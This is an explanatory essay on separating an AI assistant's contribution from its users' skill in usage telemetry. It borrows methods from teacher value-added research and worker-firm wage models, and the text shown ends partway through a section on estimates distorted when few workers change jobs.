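# Separating an AI Assistant's Contribution from Its Users' Skill in Field Data

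## Why a usage log does not show who deserves the credit

Telemetry is the data a product automatically collects about its use. For an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, it includes the text of each conversation, the model that answered, the time of the conversation, and the age of the account. AI companies and outside researchers use these records to estimate how capable a model is, how much it helps people with their work, and whether it harms them. But a person and an assistant produce each result together, so every such estimate depends on separating their contributions. Much of the method for doing this comes from economists, who faced the same problem long before AI when they tried to measure how much of a pupil's progress came from the teacher.

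A user pastes a failing Python script into an assistant, picks a model from the menu, and after ten minutes of back and forth has a script that runs. The log holds the prompt, the model's name, the transcript, the timestamps and the account's age. It may also hold a judgment of whether the user got what they wanted. An AI classifier usually makes that judgment by reading the transcript, so "judged success" is a better name for it than "success". For *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its consumer product and had Claude itself assess each one. Claude judged 67% of them successful. Anthropic checked its classifiers against a human researcher on a small set of transcripts, and claims only that they are directionally accurate.

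Several things never enter the log:

- what this user would have produced without the assistant
- how good they were at Python beforehand
- the tasks they never brought, because they expected the assistant to fail or found it quicker to do the work themselves
- whether the script still ran the next day

A usage log doesn't record whether a user could have managed alone, but a classifier can guess. Claude, used by Anthropic for this purpose, estimated that users could have managed alone for 82% of software requests and 96% of requests about managing everyday life. It guessed from the conversation text, and nobody observed the users attempting the tasks alone. Records from Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies build on its models, contain even less information because each is a single prompt and response with no link to earlier exchanges.

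### The outcome equation

A simple equation helps to keep the parts separate:

outcome = user effect + model effect + task difficulty + match effect + noise

Read the outcome as the chance that a session succeeds, and each term as points added to or taken from an average.

The user effect is the part of the outcome that stays the same for a person across assistants and tasks. Someone who knows Python, describes the bug properly and notices a wrong answer will do better with any model. The model effect is the change in outcome if the same person did the same task with a different model. Task difficulty is negative for a hard task. The match effect is the extra gain or loss when a particular person works with a particular model, beyond their separate effects. For example, terse answers may suit an expert but confuse a beginner. Noise is whatever remains, such as randomness in the model's output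 or a user having a bad day.

The noise also includes the classifier's random mistakes, but not its systematic ones. If the classifier overrates long answers, it raises the score of every wordy model, and the increase looks exactly like a model effect.

Each session gives one number, which depends on five unknowns. More sessions help separate those unknowns only if some users work with more than one model. If each user only ever used one model, an analyst could add ten points to the skill estimate for model A's users and subtract ten from the estimate for model A itself. The new figures would fit the log equally well, however many sessions it contained.

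### Four quantities that people confuse

Much of the confusion starts with the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists its competing uses. The research organisation RAND uses it for any rise in human performance that comes from access to AI. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. These are different quantities, and at least four are worth separating.

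| Quantity | What one compares | What a log offers |
|---|---|---|
| Model effect | The same person on the same task, with model A and with model B | Both sides only where people use both models on similar tasks |
| Assistance effect | The same person on the same task, with the assistant and without it | One side |
| The model's performance alone | The model's answer to the full task, with no person in between, against a correct answer | Neither side, though one can rerun stored prompts |
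| The user's skill with AI | Different people on the same task with the same model | Both sides, but people bring different tasks |

In a hypothetical example, an expert succeeds 85% of the time with model B and would succeed 75% of the time alone. A novice succeeds 55% of the time with B and would succeed 20% of the time alone. The assistance effect is therefore 10 percentage points for the expert and 35 for the novice. The log contains only the success rates with B, so the assistant appears to perform best with the expert.

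*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well language models performed alone and how much they helped people. The experiment gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group did better than they did. The models performed very well alone, but the assistance effect, measured against people's usual sources, was negative for this outcome. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now and the size of the gap may well have changed, but the experiment still clearly shows that a model's performance alone can't stand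 in for a measure of how much it helps people.

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when working alone, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, who often left out symptoms. Participants then omitted many of the correct suggestions from their final answers. A judge that read only the transcripts could easily have counted about two thirds of the conversations as successes.

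Skill with AI also seems to differ from skill at the task. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann fitted a statistical model with separate terms for what people can do alone and what they can do with an AI, and two traits explained the data better than one. A user effect estimated from a log combines both skills, because the log has no record of the person working alone.

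Even with a clean experiment, researchers still have to choose what to compare people using AI with. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments, all from before the current generation of models. People with AI did clearly better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. In the same experiments, they did worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone.

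### When the better model looks worse

Suppose switching from model A to model B raises everyone's success rate by 5 percentage points. Novices succeed 50% of the time with A and 55% with B, while experts succeed 80% of the time with A and 85% with B. Tasks are equally hard throughout and there is no match effect, but experts make up 80% of A's users and 20% of B's.

Model A's average is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%.

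Model B's average is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 55 = 61%.

The better model trails by 13 points in the usage log. With equally skilled users, it would lead by 5 points. But experts score 30 points higher than novices, and the better model's share of expert users is 60 percentage points lower, which reduces its average score by 18 points relative to the other model's.

This kind of non-random pairing is called sorting, and it causes selection bias in the comparison because the groups differed before the assistant did anything. Every figure in the example is correct, including the 61% success rate for B's users, but it is a mistake to interpret the gap between the averages as a model effect.

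Models can also differ in the tasks they receive, not only in who uses them. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users chose Opus, the company's most capable class of model at the time, for 34% of tasks typical of software developers and 12% of tasks typical of tutors. In Anthropic's earlier sample, Claude judged 61% of software requests successful, compared with 78% of requests about everyday life. If people reserve the strongest model for the work that fails most often, its average success rate will be lower as a result. The same problem can arise when software chooses the model. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model will look worse than it is.

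Ratings can also overstate a model's quality when users choose the model that suits them. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its summaries highly. The rating reflects a good match and is little guide to how other readers would rate the same model. Without further information, we can't tell whether a raw average is too high or too low.

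### What randomisation removes

Randomisation lets chance, rather than the user, decide which model each user gets. In the two-model example, flipping a coin for each user would give A and B the same mix of experts and novices. If half of all users were experts, A would average 65% and B 70%, and B's 5-point lead would reappear. Random assignment balances traits that nobody recorded, such as prior skill or patience, as well as those in the log. It does so only on average, so a small trial can still end up with uneven groups.

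A trial that randomises people between two models measures the effect of using one model rather than the other. However large it is, it cannot measure the effect of having an assistant, because nobody in it works alone. Measuring that effect requires randomising people between an assistant and no assistant.

The result is also an average over the people in the trial. If B in the example instead added 10 points for experts and nothing for novices (a match effect), A's current users would gain 8 points on average by switching to B. B's current users would be only 2 points better off on average than they would be with A. Both figures are correct, and which one a trial finds depends on whom it recruits.

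Random assignment leaves some problems unsolved. People in the control group may use AI anyway, and a company may update its model halfway through the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists both threats. Randomization also does not correct a biased judge. As Frauen and colleagues point out, judging more examples only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

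Trials also cost money and annoy users, so they tend to be small. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the resulting problem in research on AI and learning, where the studies that can identify effects are small and tied to one setting, and the large datasets do not record the outcome.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under certain assumptions, a small randomised trial plus the ability to rerun each model on stored prompts is enough to recover how well each model would do if everyone used it. A large usage log isn't required, but it makes the estimate more precise. They tested this on news summaries with simulated user choices. With 20 randomised outcomes, methods that also used the log led to better model recommendations than the trial alone. With 200, the trial alone led to marginally better recommendations, even when the other methods had 20,000 log entries.

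The proof, however, covers only a single prompt and a single answer, where the model's output depends on the prompt and not on who is asking. In the ten-minute debugging session, the user's second message depended on the model's first reply, so running another model on the stored conversation wouldn't show what the user would have typed in response to that model.

### What fixed effects remove

Without a trial, the usual tool is the fixed effect, a separate constant for each user, task or model that limits comparisons to data from the same user, task or model. With user fixed effects, an expert who has used both models is compared only with themselves, 85% against 80%, and so is a novice, 55% against 50%. This removes the effect of the uneven mix of users and recovers the 5-point difference between the models.

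Comparing each user's own results across models removes the effect of anything constant about that person, whether or not the log records it. But people who only ever use one model add nothing to this comparison, so the result depends entirely on those who switch. The comparison also doesn't remove the effect of things that change between a person's sessions, such as task difficulty. If experts would succeed at the same tasks 80% of the time with A and 85% with B, but they take harder tasks to B that lower their success rate by 10 points, they will succeed only 75% of the time with B. B will then look worse than A, even though each user is compared only with themselves.

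Task fixed effects control for differences in what users ask for if the task labels are fine enough. Anthropic's *Learning curves* uses them to compare users within clusters of requests that are narrow for a usage log. One cluster covers corporate financial analysis, valuation and modelling. Even within that cluster, one user could ask for a ratio and another for a full valuation.

Controlling for task type can change which AI coding agent appears better. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers merge or decline, from five agents. Acceptance rates ranged from 55.4% for performance work to 84.0% for routine chores, and the agents had different mixes of tasks. OpenAI's Codex had a higher overall acceptance rate than Devin, another agent (77.9% versus 61.6%), but Devin had the higher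 rate on tests (64.7% versus 59.6%). Comparing agents within task types still does not control for the developers' expertise, as the paper acknowledges.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, examined human involvement in 33,596 pull requests from the same source. Requests that credited a co-author, usually a human, merged 53.8% of the time, compared with 79.8% for the rest, so human help appeared to do harm. But most of the requests came from Codex, which had a high merge rate and rarely credited a co-author. Within Copilot's requests, the co-authored ones merged more often than the rest by 41 percentage points, and within Devin's by 34.

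The gaps between co-authored and solo requests are weak evidence that human help works, because they shrank as the researchers controlled for other differences. Within the same repository, Devin's gap shrank to 1.6 points, while Copilot's stayed at 36. Copilot's gap fell to 24 points after the researchers adjusted for the number of commits (saved changes) in each request, and to 5 among requests with more than one commit. Many of Copilot's solo requests were unfinished drafts. The 5-point figure is based on only 38 solo requests, so co-authorship could still have a moderate effect.

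### What shrinkage does, and what it leaves alone

Sorting is one reason to distrust a user's success rate. The other is that most users have few sessions.

Suppose each user has four, the average success rate is 70%, and users' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. A single session with a 70% chance of success has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging four sessions divides that by four, to 0.0525. Real differences between users add 0.10² = 0.01. The observed variance is therefore about 0.0625, of which 0.01 is real, or 16%. (Using 70% for everybody slightly overstates the noise. The exact figures are 0.06 and 17%.)

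Shrinkage multiplies each user's distance from the group average by that proportion. A user with four successes out of four is 30 points above the 70% average. Multiplying 30 by 0.16 gives 4.8, so the best guess for that user's success rate is 74.8%. For a user with one success out of four, the raw rate is 25% and the best guess is 62.8%. If each user had 100 sessions, the multiplier would be 0.83.

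*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) sets out the general rule for the multiplier, which is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the noise variance. The true variance is not known in advance, but one can estimate it by subtracting the average noise variance from the observed variance. A hierarchical model applies shrinkage automatically because it estimates the individual effects and their spread together. In the paper's example of elementary schools in one North Carolina district, the multiplier averaged 0.81, but each school had about 85 pupils per grade, which is much more data than four sessions provide.

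Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for some people, such as an exceptional user whose estimate is pulled toward the middle. Hull and Kolesár also warn against using the spread of the shrunken estimates to measure the spread of skill. In the example, the true standard deviation of skill is 10 points, but the raw success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points and the shrunken estimates have one of 4.

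The shrinkage rule corrects only for noise. It assumes that the estimates are right on average before shrinking, and sorting breaks that assumption. If Model A in the earlier example had a million sessions, its 74% would contain almost no noise, the multiplier would be close to 1, and A would keep its undeserved lead.

### The same problem with harm

The equation also applies to bad outcomes, such as a spell of severe loneliness. People already at risk may use an assistant more. Suppose that 30% of at-risk people and 5% of others will be severely lonely in a given month, however much they use the assistant, and that at-risk people make up 40% of heavy users and 10% of light users. Then 15% of heavy users will be severely lonely that month, twice the 7.5% rate among light users, even though the assistant had no effect.

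The bias could also be in the opposite direction if people in serious trouble stop using the product and drop out of the log. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations on Claude.ai that might disempower the user, predicts that rates will differ between providers partly because different models attract different people. The study examined conversations one at a time, so it usually couldn't show whether anyone acted on the advice.

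## Teacher value-added: how the estimates were attacked and tested

The outcome equation also applies to schools, with pupils in place of users and teachers in place of models. A child's score at the end of the year depends on the teacher, but also on what the child already knew, home, classmates and luck. Principals rarely assign pupils to classes at random. School districts still wanted to reward good teachers and dismiss bad ones, so they needed an estimate of the teacher's contribution alone, known as value-added. American economists have argued for about twenty years over whether these estimates are fair, and their methods for checking them carry over to AI usage logs better than the estimates themselves do.

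### How to estimate a teacher's value-added

Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, set out a typical method. It begins with a regression, a formula fitted to past data, that predicts each pupil's score from things the teacher did not control:

score this year = last year's score + pupil's background + class averages + residual

Fitting the model gives each of the first three terms its own weight. Background includes race, sex and whether the child is still learning English. The model includes class averages because classmates affect how much a child learns. Scores are in standard deviations, so a child at +1 did better than about 84% of the others.

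If a girl scored −0.5 last year, the regression might predict −0.4 for her this year. If she then scores −0.2, her residual, the part of her score that the regression did not predict, is +0.2. If the residuals of all her teacher's pupils average +0.15, the teacher's raw value-added is +0.15.

The last step is to shrink the figure with a multiplier, because one class is a small sample. Kane and colleagues found the multiplier by checking how well a teacher's value-added in one year predicted the same teacher's in another. It was 0.396 in elementary-school maths, which reduces the +0.15 to about +0.06, and only 0.117 in middle-school English.

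Kane and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this way of finding the multiplier. If a teacher gets children with the same unrecorded advantage every year, such as parents who pay for tutoring, the estimates will be stable from year to year. The method treats that stability as a sign of teaching skill, so it shrinks the estimates too little and attributes the effect of the tutoring to the teacher.

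### Fifth-grade teachers who "affected" fourth grade

A teacher can't change what a child learned the year before they met. Rothstein (2010), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, used this fact to test value-added models. With data from North Carolina, he estimated the "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on their pupils' gains in fourth grade. The true effects are zero, but he found large ones, and all three of the common value-added models he examined failed the test.

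The obvious explanation is that children whose fourth-grade years had gone differently were sorted to different fifth-grade teachers. This can bias the fifth-grade estimates because part of any year's gain is luck. Suppose two fifth-grade teachers are equally good, but one gets the children who gained most in fourth grade. If 0.1 of that gain came from luck on the test day, it will disappear by the next test, so the children's measured fifth-grade gain will be 0.1 too low and their teacher will look worse than the other. Consistent with this, Rothstein found that a pupil's unexplained gains in neighbouring years were negatively correlated, at about −0.2. A fixed effect for each pupil would not solve this, since luck changes from one year to the next.

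Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, replied that the test detects sorting, which does not bias the estimates if the regression controls for whatever the school sorted on. For example, fourth-grade spring test results often arrive too late to be used in assigning pupils to fifth-grade classes, so many schools may use third-grade scores instead. Fifth-grade teachers will then "predict" their pupils' third-grade scores. But the estimates for those teachers are still unbiased if third-grade scores affect fifth-grade learning only through the fourth-grade score, which the regression includes.

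Goldhaber and Chaplin then simulated 16,000 pupils and 800 teachers. Because they knew the true teacher effects in the simulation, they could compare Rothstein's test with a direct test for bias. For both tests, a value above 1.11 is statistically significant.

| What decided the class lists (plus some chance) | Rothstein's test | Direct test for bias | Correlation of estimated and true effects, without noise |
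|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the last two years | 8.34 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Last year's score and last year's teacher | 8.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Last year's score only | 1.27 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| A hidden factor that first appeared that year | 1.00 | 3.34 | 0.60 |

In the first three rows, the test flags estimates that are nearly perfect. This happens in the third row even though the regression controls for the one thing the school sorted on. The cause there is fitting straight lines to curved relationships.

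The last row shows a more serious problem with relying on the test. The estimates are badly biased, but the test does not detect the bias because a factor that appears in the same year as the new teacher does not affect earlier scores.

Rothstein himself wrote, in a passage Goldhaber and Chaplin quote, that his test is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias. Kinsler (2012), in *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models*, added that the tests perform poorly in small samples. Koedel and Betts repeated the exercise in 2009 and confirmed Rothstein's result for estimates based on a single year but, as Goldhaber and Chaplin report, found no evidence of bias once they followed teachers over several classes. We would expect this if much of the sorting comes from which children a teacher happens to get in a given year.

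I think Rothstein showed that schools sort pupils in ways that could bias the estimates, but left open how large the bias is. Measuring it requires reassigning teachers.

### Moving the teachers by lottery

Kane and Staiger published an experimental test of value-added estimates in 2008. They estimated value-added for teachers in Los Angeles from years when schools had assigned pupils as usual. Then they randomly assigned teachers within 78 pairs of classrooms, each pair in the same school, and checked whether the earlier estimates predicted which class in each pair would do better. Estimates that controlled for pupils' earlier scores predicted the differences without detectable bias, though an experiment this small could have missed a moderate bias.

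The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, repeated the idea on a larger scale. Kane and colleagues rated teachers in six school districts on their 2009–10 classes, combining value-added with scores for videotaped lessons and pupil survey responses. For the following year, principals drew up class lists, and RAND randomly assigned the lists among teachers of the same grade and subject in the same school. The main sample had 1,181 teachers of grades four to eight.

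Many schools and families did not stick to the lottery. In Dallas, 66% of pupils stayed all year with the teacher they had drawn, compared with 27% in Memphis. Some pupils moved away, some teachers left or changed grades, and some schools ignored the assignments altogether. Comparing pupils by the teacher they actually had would have reintroduced sorting, because pupils and teachers did not move at random.

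Kane and colleagues instead used instrumental variables, which compares pupils by the teacher they were randomly assigned and then corrects for pupils who switched. Suppose two assigned teachers' ratings differ by 10 points, but so many pupils switch that the ratings of the teachers they actually have differ by only 3 on average. If the ratings are right, the pupils' scores should also differ by 3 points. If the scores differ by only 1.5, the ratings exaggerate the differences between teachers by a factor of two. In the trial, as in this example, only about 30% of the assigned difference remained after pupils switched.

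According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises randomised trials, each unit of predicted difference corresponded to 0.96 units of actual difference on state tests (1 would be a perfect prediction). On supplementary tests, which asked for more writing and analysis, the figure was 0.66.

The lottery never moved a teacher to another school, so it can't show whether the ratings are fair between schools. The trial also left out many classes for children with special needs, because principals had to consider every teacher in a group capable of teaching any of its class lists. Before the lottery, persistent sorting of pupils within schools was weaker among the randomised teachers than among their colleagues (a standard deviation of 0.30 in pupils' earlier maths scores, against 0.44), and the ratings may be less accurate where sorting is stronger.

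A good result for test scores does not extend to every other outcome a teacher might influence. *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors* (Blazar, 2018) also compared ordinary estimates with results under random assignment. The estimates contained information about teachers, but some remained substantially biased, and Blazar recommends them for low-stakes uses such as choosing a teacher's training.

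### Using the teachers who come and go

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, tested value-added without running an experiment. They used the moves teachers make between schools and grades every year, along with school and tax records for more than a million children.

Suppose a school has four fifth-grade classes of equal size, and a teacher with a value-added of +0.20 is replaced by one with a value-added of 0. The grade's average value-added falls by 0.05. If the estimates are right, and next year's children are otherwise like this year's, the grade's average test score should fall by the same amount. Because the comparison uses the whole grade, it doesn't matter which child is in which classroom. Chetty and colleagues estimated each teacher's value-added from other years, so that the same test scores wouldn't appear on both sides of the comparison.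 They also allowed a teacher's value-added to drift from year to year.

Scores changed by about 97% of what the estimates predicted. The 2.6% shortfall is the forecast bias, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The tax records allowed a second check because they contained facts about the parents that the value-added model had not used. Leaving those facts out had made very little difference to the estimates.

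Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got the same results, but he did not believe them because the data violated the test's assumption that the children stay much the same when better teachers arrive. In grades where teachers' average value-added rose, the new children also had higher scores from the year before. A teacher who has just joined the fifth grade can't have raised the children's fourth-grade scores. A school whose neighbourhood is getting richer, for example, might attract both stronger teachers and stronger pupils, and the test would then attribute the pupils' advantage to the teachers.

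Rothstein also objected to the treatment of missing data. A teacher who appears in only one year has no estimate from other years, and Chetty and colleagues had left such teachers' classes out. Without those classes, the comparison no longer covers the whole grade, so the way students are assigned to classes can affect the result again. After adjusting for the differences in preparation, Rothstein estimated that the variance of the bias was perhaps 10 to 35% of the variance of teachers' true effects.

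The published reply by Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), also called *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, disputes each step. Its main argument rests on a simulation. The authors created artificial data in which their own assumptions held exactly, ran Rothstein's analysis on it, and reproduced his findings. His check on earlier scores therefore indicates a problem even when the design is valid.

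One reason is that some teachers move up a grade with their pupils. Suppose a very good fifth-grade teacher leaves after 1994. She may have taught some of that year's fifth-graders in fourth grade in 1993 and raised their scores then. She can't have taught the next year's fifth-graders in fourth grade, because she was teaching fifth grade in 1994. When she leaves, the grade's value-added and its pupils' earlier scores both fall, even without any sorting.

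Rothstein had filled in values for the missing teachers, and Chetty and colleagues showed in their reply that this creates a bias of its own. In the parts of the data where no teacher was missing, they found about as little forecast bias as before.

The reply weakens Rothstein's evidence considerably, because a check that fails on valid data can't show that a design is invalid. But the reply doesn't prove that the children in North Carolina were alike. The lottery results are more helpful, since better-prepared cohorts can't explain them, and they agree with Chetty and colleagues' results for teachers within the same school. Both sides accept that value-added contains real information about teachers, but they dispute how much error comes with it.

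### Right on average, wrong for each teacher

Even a forecast bias of exactly zero would not make the individual estimates right. Take four teachers, with effects in points on a test:

| Teacher | Estimated effect | True effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +8 | −4 |
| B | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| C | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −8 | +4 |

The two teachers with an estimate of +4 have true effects that average +4, and the two with an estimate of −4 have true effects that average −4. If all four are randomly assigned to new classes, the predicted 8-point gap between the pairs will appear in full, so forecast bias is zero. Yet every estimate is wrong by 4 points, and a district that used them would give B a bonus and C a warning, although B and C are equally good.

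The example also shows why the two sides' percentages are hard to compare. The errors in the table have a variance of 16 and the true effects a variance of 32, so the bias is 50% by Rothstein's measure, while the forecast bias is zero. His actual range of 10 to 35% is a ratio of variances, which are in squared units. In standard deviations, the bias would be about a third to three fifths as large as the true differences between teachers, which would matter a lot to someone whose job depended on the estimate.

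Kane and colleagues give a similar warning about their own trial. Some teachers they had rated in the bottom tenth later produced larger gains than teachers with higher ratings.

### Combining school lotteries with ordinary estimates

Districts also compare schools, and sorting may be stronger between schools than between teachers because families choose schools. Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added*, used admission lotteries at popular Boston schools to test whether ordinary value-added estimates correctly predict how a child who wins a place at a particular school will do. The estimates failed this test, which is harder to pass than a test for low forecast bias because errors at different schools can't cancel out.

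Lottery estimates are unbiased, but they can't simply replace the ordinary estimates. Some schools have more places than applicants and hold no lottery, and the lotteries that do take place may involve few children, which makes the estimates noisy. The ordinary estimates are biased, but they cover every school and have little noise.

Angrist and colleagues combined the ordinary and lottery estimates in a hierarchical model. As a simplified example, suppose the differences between the two estimates have a variance of 125 across many schools, and noise in the lotteries accounts for 100 of it. The remaining 25 must be bias in the ordinary estimates. The ordinary estimates are therefore typically off by 5 points and the lottery estimates by 10. Weighting each estimate by one over its error variance gives the ordinary estimate 80% of the weight and the lottery estimate 20%. A school with an ordinary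 estimate of +10 and a lottery estimate of +2 gets a combined estimate of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The combined estimate is typically off by about 4.5 points, less than either estimate alone.

The real model is more complicated, partly because a lottery compares a school with the schools its losers attend, and partly because some winners don't enroll. But the principle is the same, and as before, the combined estimate is still biased because it gives most of the weight to a biased source. Angrist and colleagues accept this because its total error is smaller. Their simulations also suggest that a district acting on the ordinary, biased estimates would probably still raise achievement substantially, and that adding the lotteries would raise it further.

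*Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2024) is a later paper by the same four economists. It compares children who had the same chance of a place at each school, which is known from the school assignment system. This removes much of the sorting, even for schools that are not full.

### The same tests for an AI assistant

Rothstein's test can be applied to a usage log by checking whether the model a user later adopts predicts their success before they adopted it. Suppose everyone uses model A in May, and some people switch to model B in June. In June, the switchers succeed 82% of the time with B, and those who stayed with A succeed 71% of the time, an 11-point lead for B. But in May, when both groups used A, the future switchers already succeeded 78% of the time and the others 70%. B can't have caused that 8-point gap, so most of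 its lead in June is probably due to sorting.

The dispute over teachers gives two reasons why the 3 points left after subtracting 8 from 11 may not all be the model effect. One is that users may switch models after a run of bad luck. Suppose a user who normally succeeds 70% of the time has a bad month at 60%, blames the model and switches. Their success rate would have returned to 70% the next month with either model, but the log shows a 10-point improvement after the switch.

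The other is the hidden factor in the last row of Goldhaber and Chaplin's table. If a user starts a harder project in June and moves to B, the stronger model, because of it, the May data will look balanced and the test will find nothing, but the comparison will still be biased against B. This may well be the usual case for assistants, since a harder task is a good reason to change models.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff warned in 2016 that value-added estimates can be correlated with earlier outcomes even when they are unbiased, because the estimates are built from historical data. An analyst who uses the May sessions both to estimate users' skill and to run the test may therefore find a correlation that is not evidence of bias.

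The log begins on the day the user signs up, so the earlier outcomes needed to estimate the assistance effect have to come from another source, such as an employer's records of finished work.

The more convincing test is whether estimates from the log predict what happens when someone reassigns the models. An analyst would write down the predictions first. If model B is 6 points ahead of model A in the log estimates, but users moved from A to B by lottery improve by only 3, then half of the predicted difference was not a model effect for those users. If many of them switch back, the correction from the Measures of Effective Teaching trial applies. Retiring a model is similar to a teacher leaving, because all of the model's users have to move. Rothstein's objection applies here too, since users and their tasks may have changed in the same month. A company that already has a small trial and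 a large log could weight the two as in the Boston example.

The trial tested its predictions on more than a thousand teachers, but a company may have only five models, and five predictions can look accurate by luck. A customer choosing between two models also needs the estimates for those two to be right, which a low average error across all the models doesn't guarantee.

The most serious weakness in the analogy between assistants and teachers is that users control an assistant in ways that a fifth-grader does not control a teacher. Users choose the subject, rewrite the instructions and switch assistants partway through a task. Much of what an assistant contributes depends on how the user steers it, so the match effect, which ordinary value-added models leave out, could be large.

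The field data also lack a common test. Pupils in the same state and grade sit the same exam whoever teaches them, but users bring their own tasks, and an AI classifier that may be biased toward one model's style labels whether they succeeded. The data also lack an independent score from the year before, which was the decisive control in Los Angeles. A user's earlier success rate in the log is a poor substitute, because it depends on which tasks they brought and which model they were using then.

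Finally, a district can collect several years of results for one teacher and allow for gradual changes in the teacher's effectiveness, but an AI company may replace a model within months or update it without changing its name. By the time there is enough data to test a prediction about a model, that model may no longer be available.

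## Workers and employers: what people who switch can reveal

Economists who study pay have the same difficulty separating the effects of workers and employers. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa report in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) that differences between firms typically account for 30 to 50% of the variation in pay in the US and continental Europe. High-paying firms may pay more for the same worker, or they may employ people who would earn well anywhere. We can't tell which from a firm's average pay, just as we can't separate a model's contribution from its users' skill using its average success rate. But people change jobs, and tax and social security records show what the same person earned at each firm.

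### The wage model

Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, used such records for over a million French workers at more than 500,000 firms. Their model, in its usual form, is

pay = worker effect + employer effect + controls + noise

The worker effect stays with a person in every job, while the employer effect is the same for everyone at a firm. The controls include experience and the calendar year. Pay is in logarithms, so small effects are roughly percentages. For example, a firm with an effect of 5 points pays any worker about 5% more than a firm with an effect of zero. In France, worker effects explained more of the variation in pay than employer effects did. CollabSkill, a recent attempt to split credit between people and AI models, uses the same additive form.

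When someone changes employer, their worker effect cancels out of the change in pay, leaving the difference between the two employer effects plus any change in the controls and the noise.

### Which employers can be compared

In a made-up example, three firms are dots on a page, and a line joins two firms if anyone has moved between them. Ana moves from firm 1 to firm 3, and her pay rises by 10 points. Ben moves from firm 2 to firm 3, and his pay rises by 4 points. Cleo stays at firm 1 throughout.

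Nobody has moved between firms 1 and 2, but the lines join them through firm 3. Firm 3 pays 10 points more than firm 1 and 4 points more than firm 2, so firm 2 must pay 6 points more than firm 1. The model therefore predicts that Cleo would earn 6 points more at firm 2, although she has only worked at firm 1.

If Ben had stayed where he was, no line would reach firm 2. If he earned a lot there, the records couldn't show whether the firm pays well or he would earn a lot anywhere. Firms joined by lines, directly or through other firms, form a connected set, and the model can compare employers only within the same set. Analysts usually keep the largest set and drop the rest. Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, studied five countries. In each, the largest set contained at least 93% of workers but fewer than half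 of the firms, since many small firms had no movers to link them to the others.

### Why people move

The model assumes that moves are unrelated to the noise in pay, an assumption economists call exogenous mobility. It can hold even when workers are heavily sorted, with high earners concentrated in high-paying firms, and when more people move up than down. It fails when people move because of something that the worker and employer effects leave out. A worker might accept a job because that firm values them unusually highly. Another might be getting better at their work, so that their pay is already rising when a better firm hires them. A third might leave after an unusually bad year.

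Card, Heining and Kline (2013), in *Workplace Heterogeneity and the Rise of West German Wage Inequality*, looked for signs of all this in the pay of German men who changed jobs. They divided jobs into four groups by how much the co-workers earned, then followed each man's pay for two years before the move and two years after. Between 2002 and 2009, men who went from the lowest group to the highest gained 47 log points, a rise of about 60%. Men who went the other way lost 43 log points, or about 35%. (The percentages look lopsided, but a 60% rise followed by a 38% cut leaves pay where it started.)

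The losses from moving down were almost as large as the gains from moving up, and men who moved within the same group saw little change. If people were moving to jobs that suited them personally, they should have gained whether they moved up or down. Pay was also flat before the moves, whereas it would have been climbing or dipping if rising skill or a bad year had prompted many of them.

The check can miss cases where an employer suddenly discovers that a worker is much better or worse than it thought, and the worker leaves before their pay changes. Card and colleagues acknowledge this but point to evidence that employers usually take several years to learn how good someone is. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2018), in *A Distributional Framework for Matched Employer Employee Data*, found that workers in Sweden were more likely to move when they earned less than usual for their type of worker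 and firm. This violates the assumption, even though average pay in Germany showed no dip.

### Too few movers

Even if the assumption holds, the estimates can be badly off when few people move. Ana's 10-point rise might include 3 points of luck, but if nobody else moves between firms 1 and 3, the model attributes all 10 points to the difference between the firms.

Luck of this kind makes employer effects look more spread out than they are, as it did with users' success rates. Suppose true employer effects have a variance of 100 and the errors have a variance of 50. The estimated effects will have a variance of about 150, so the variance due to employers will look about 50% larger than it is.

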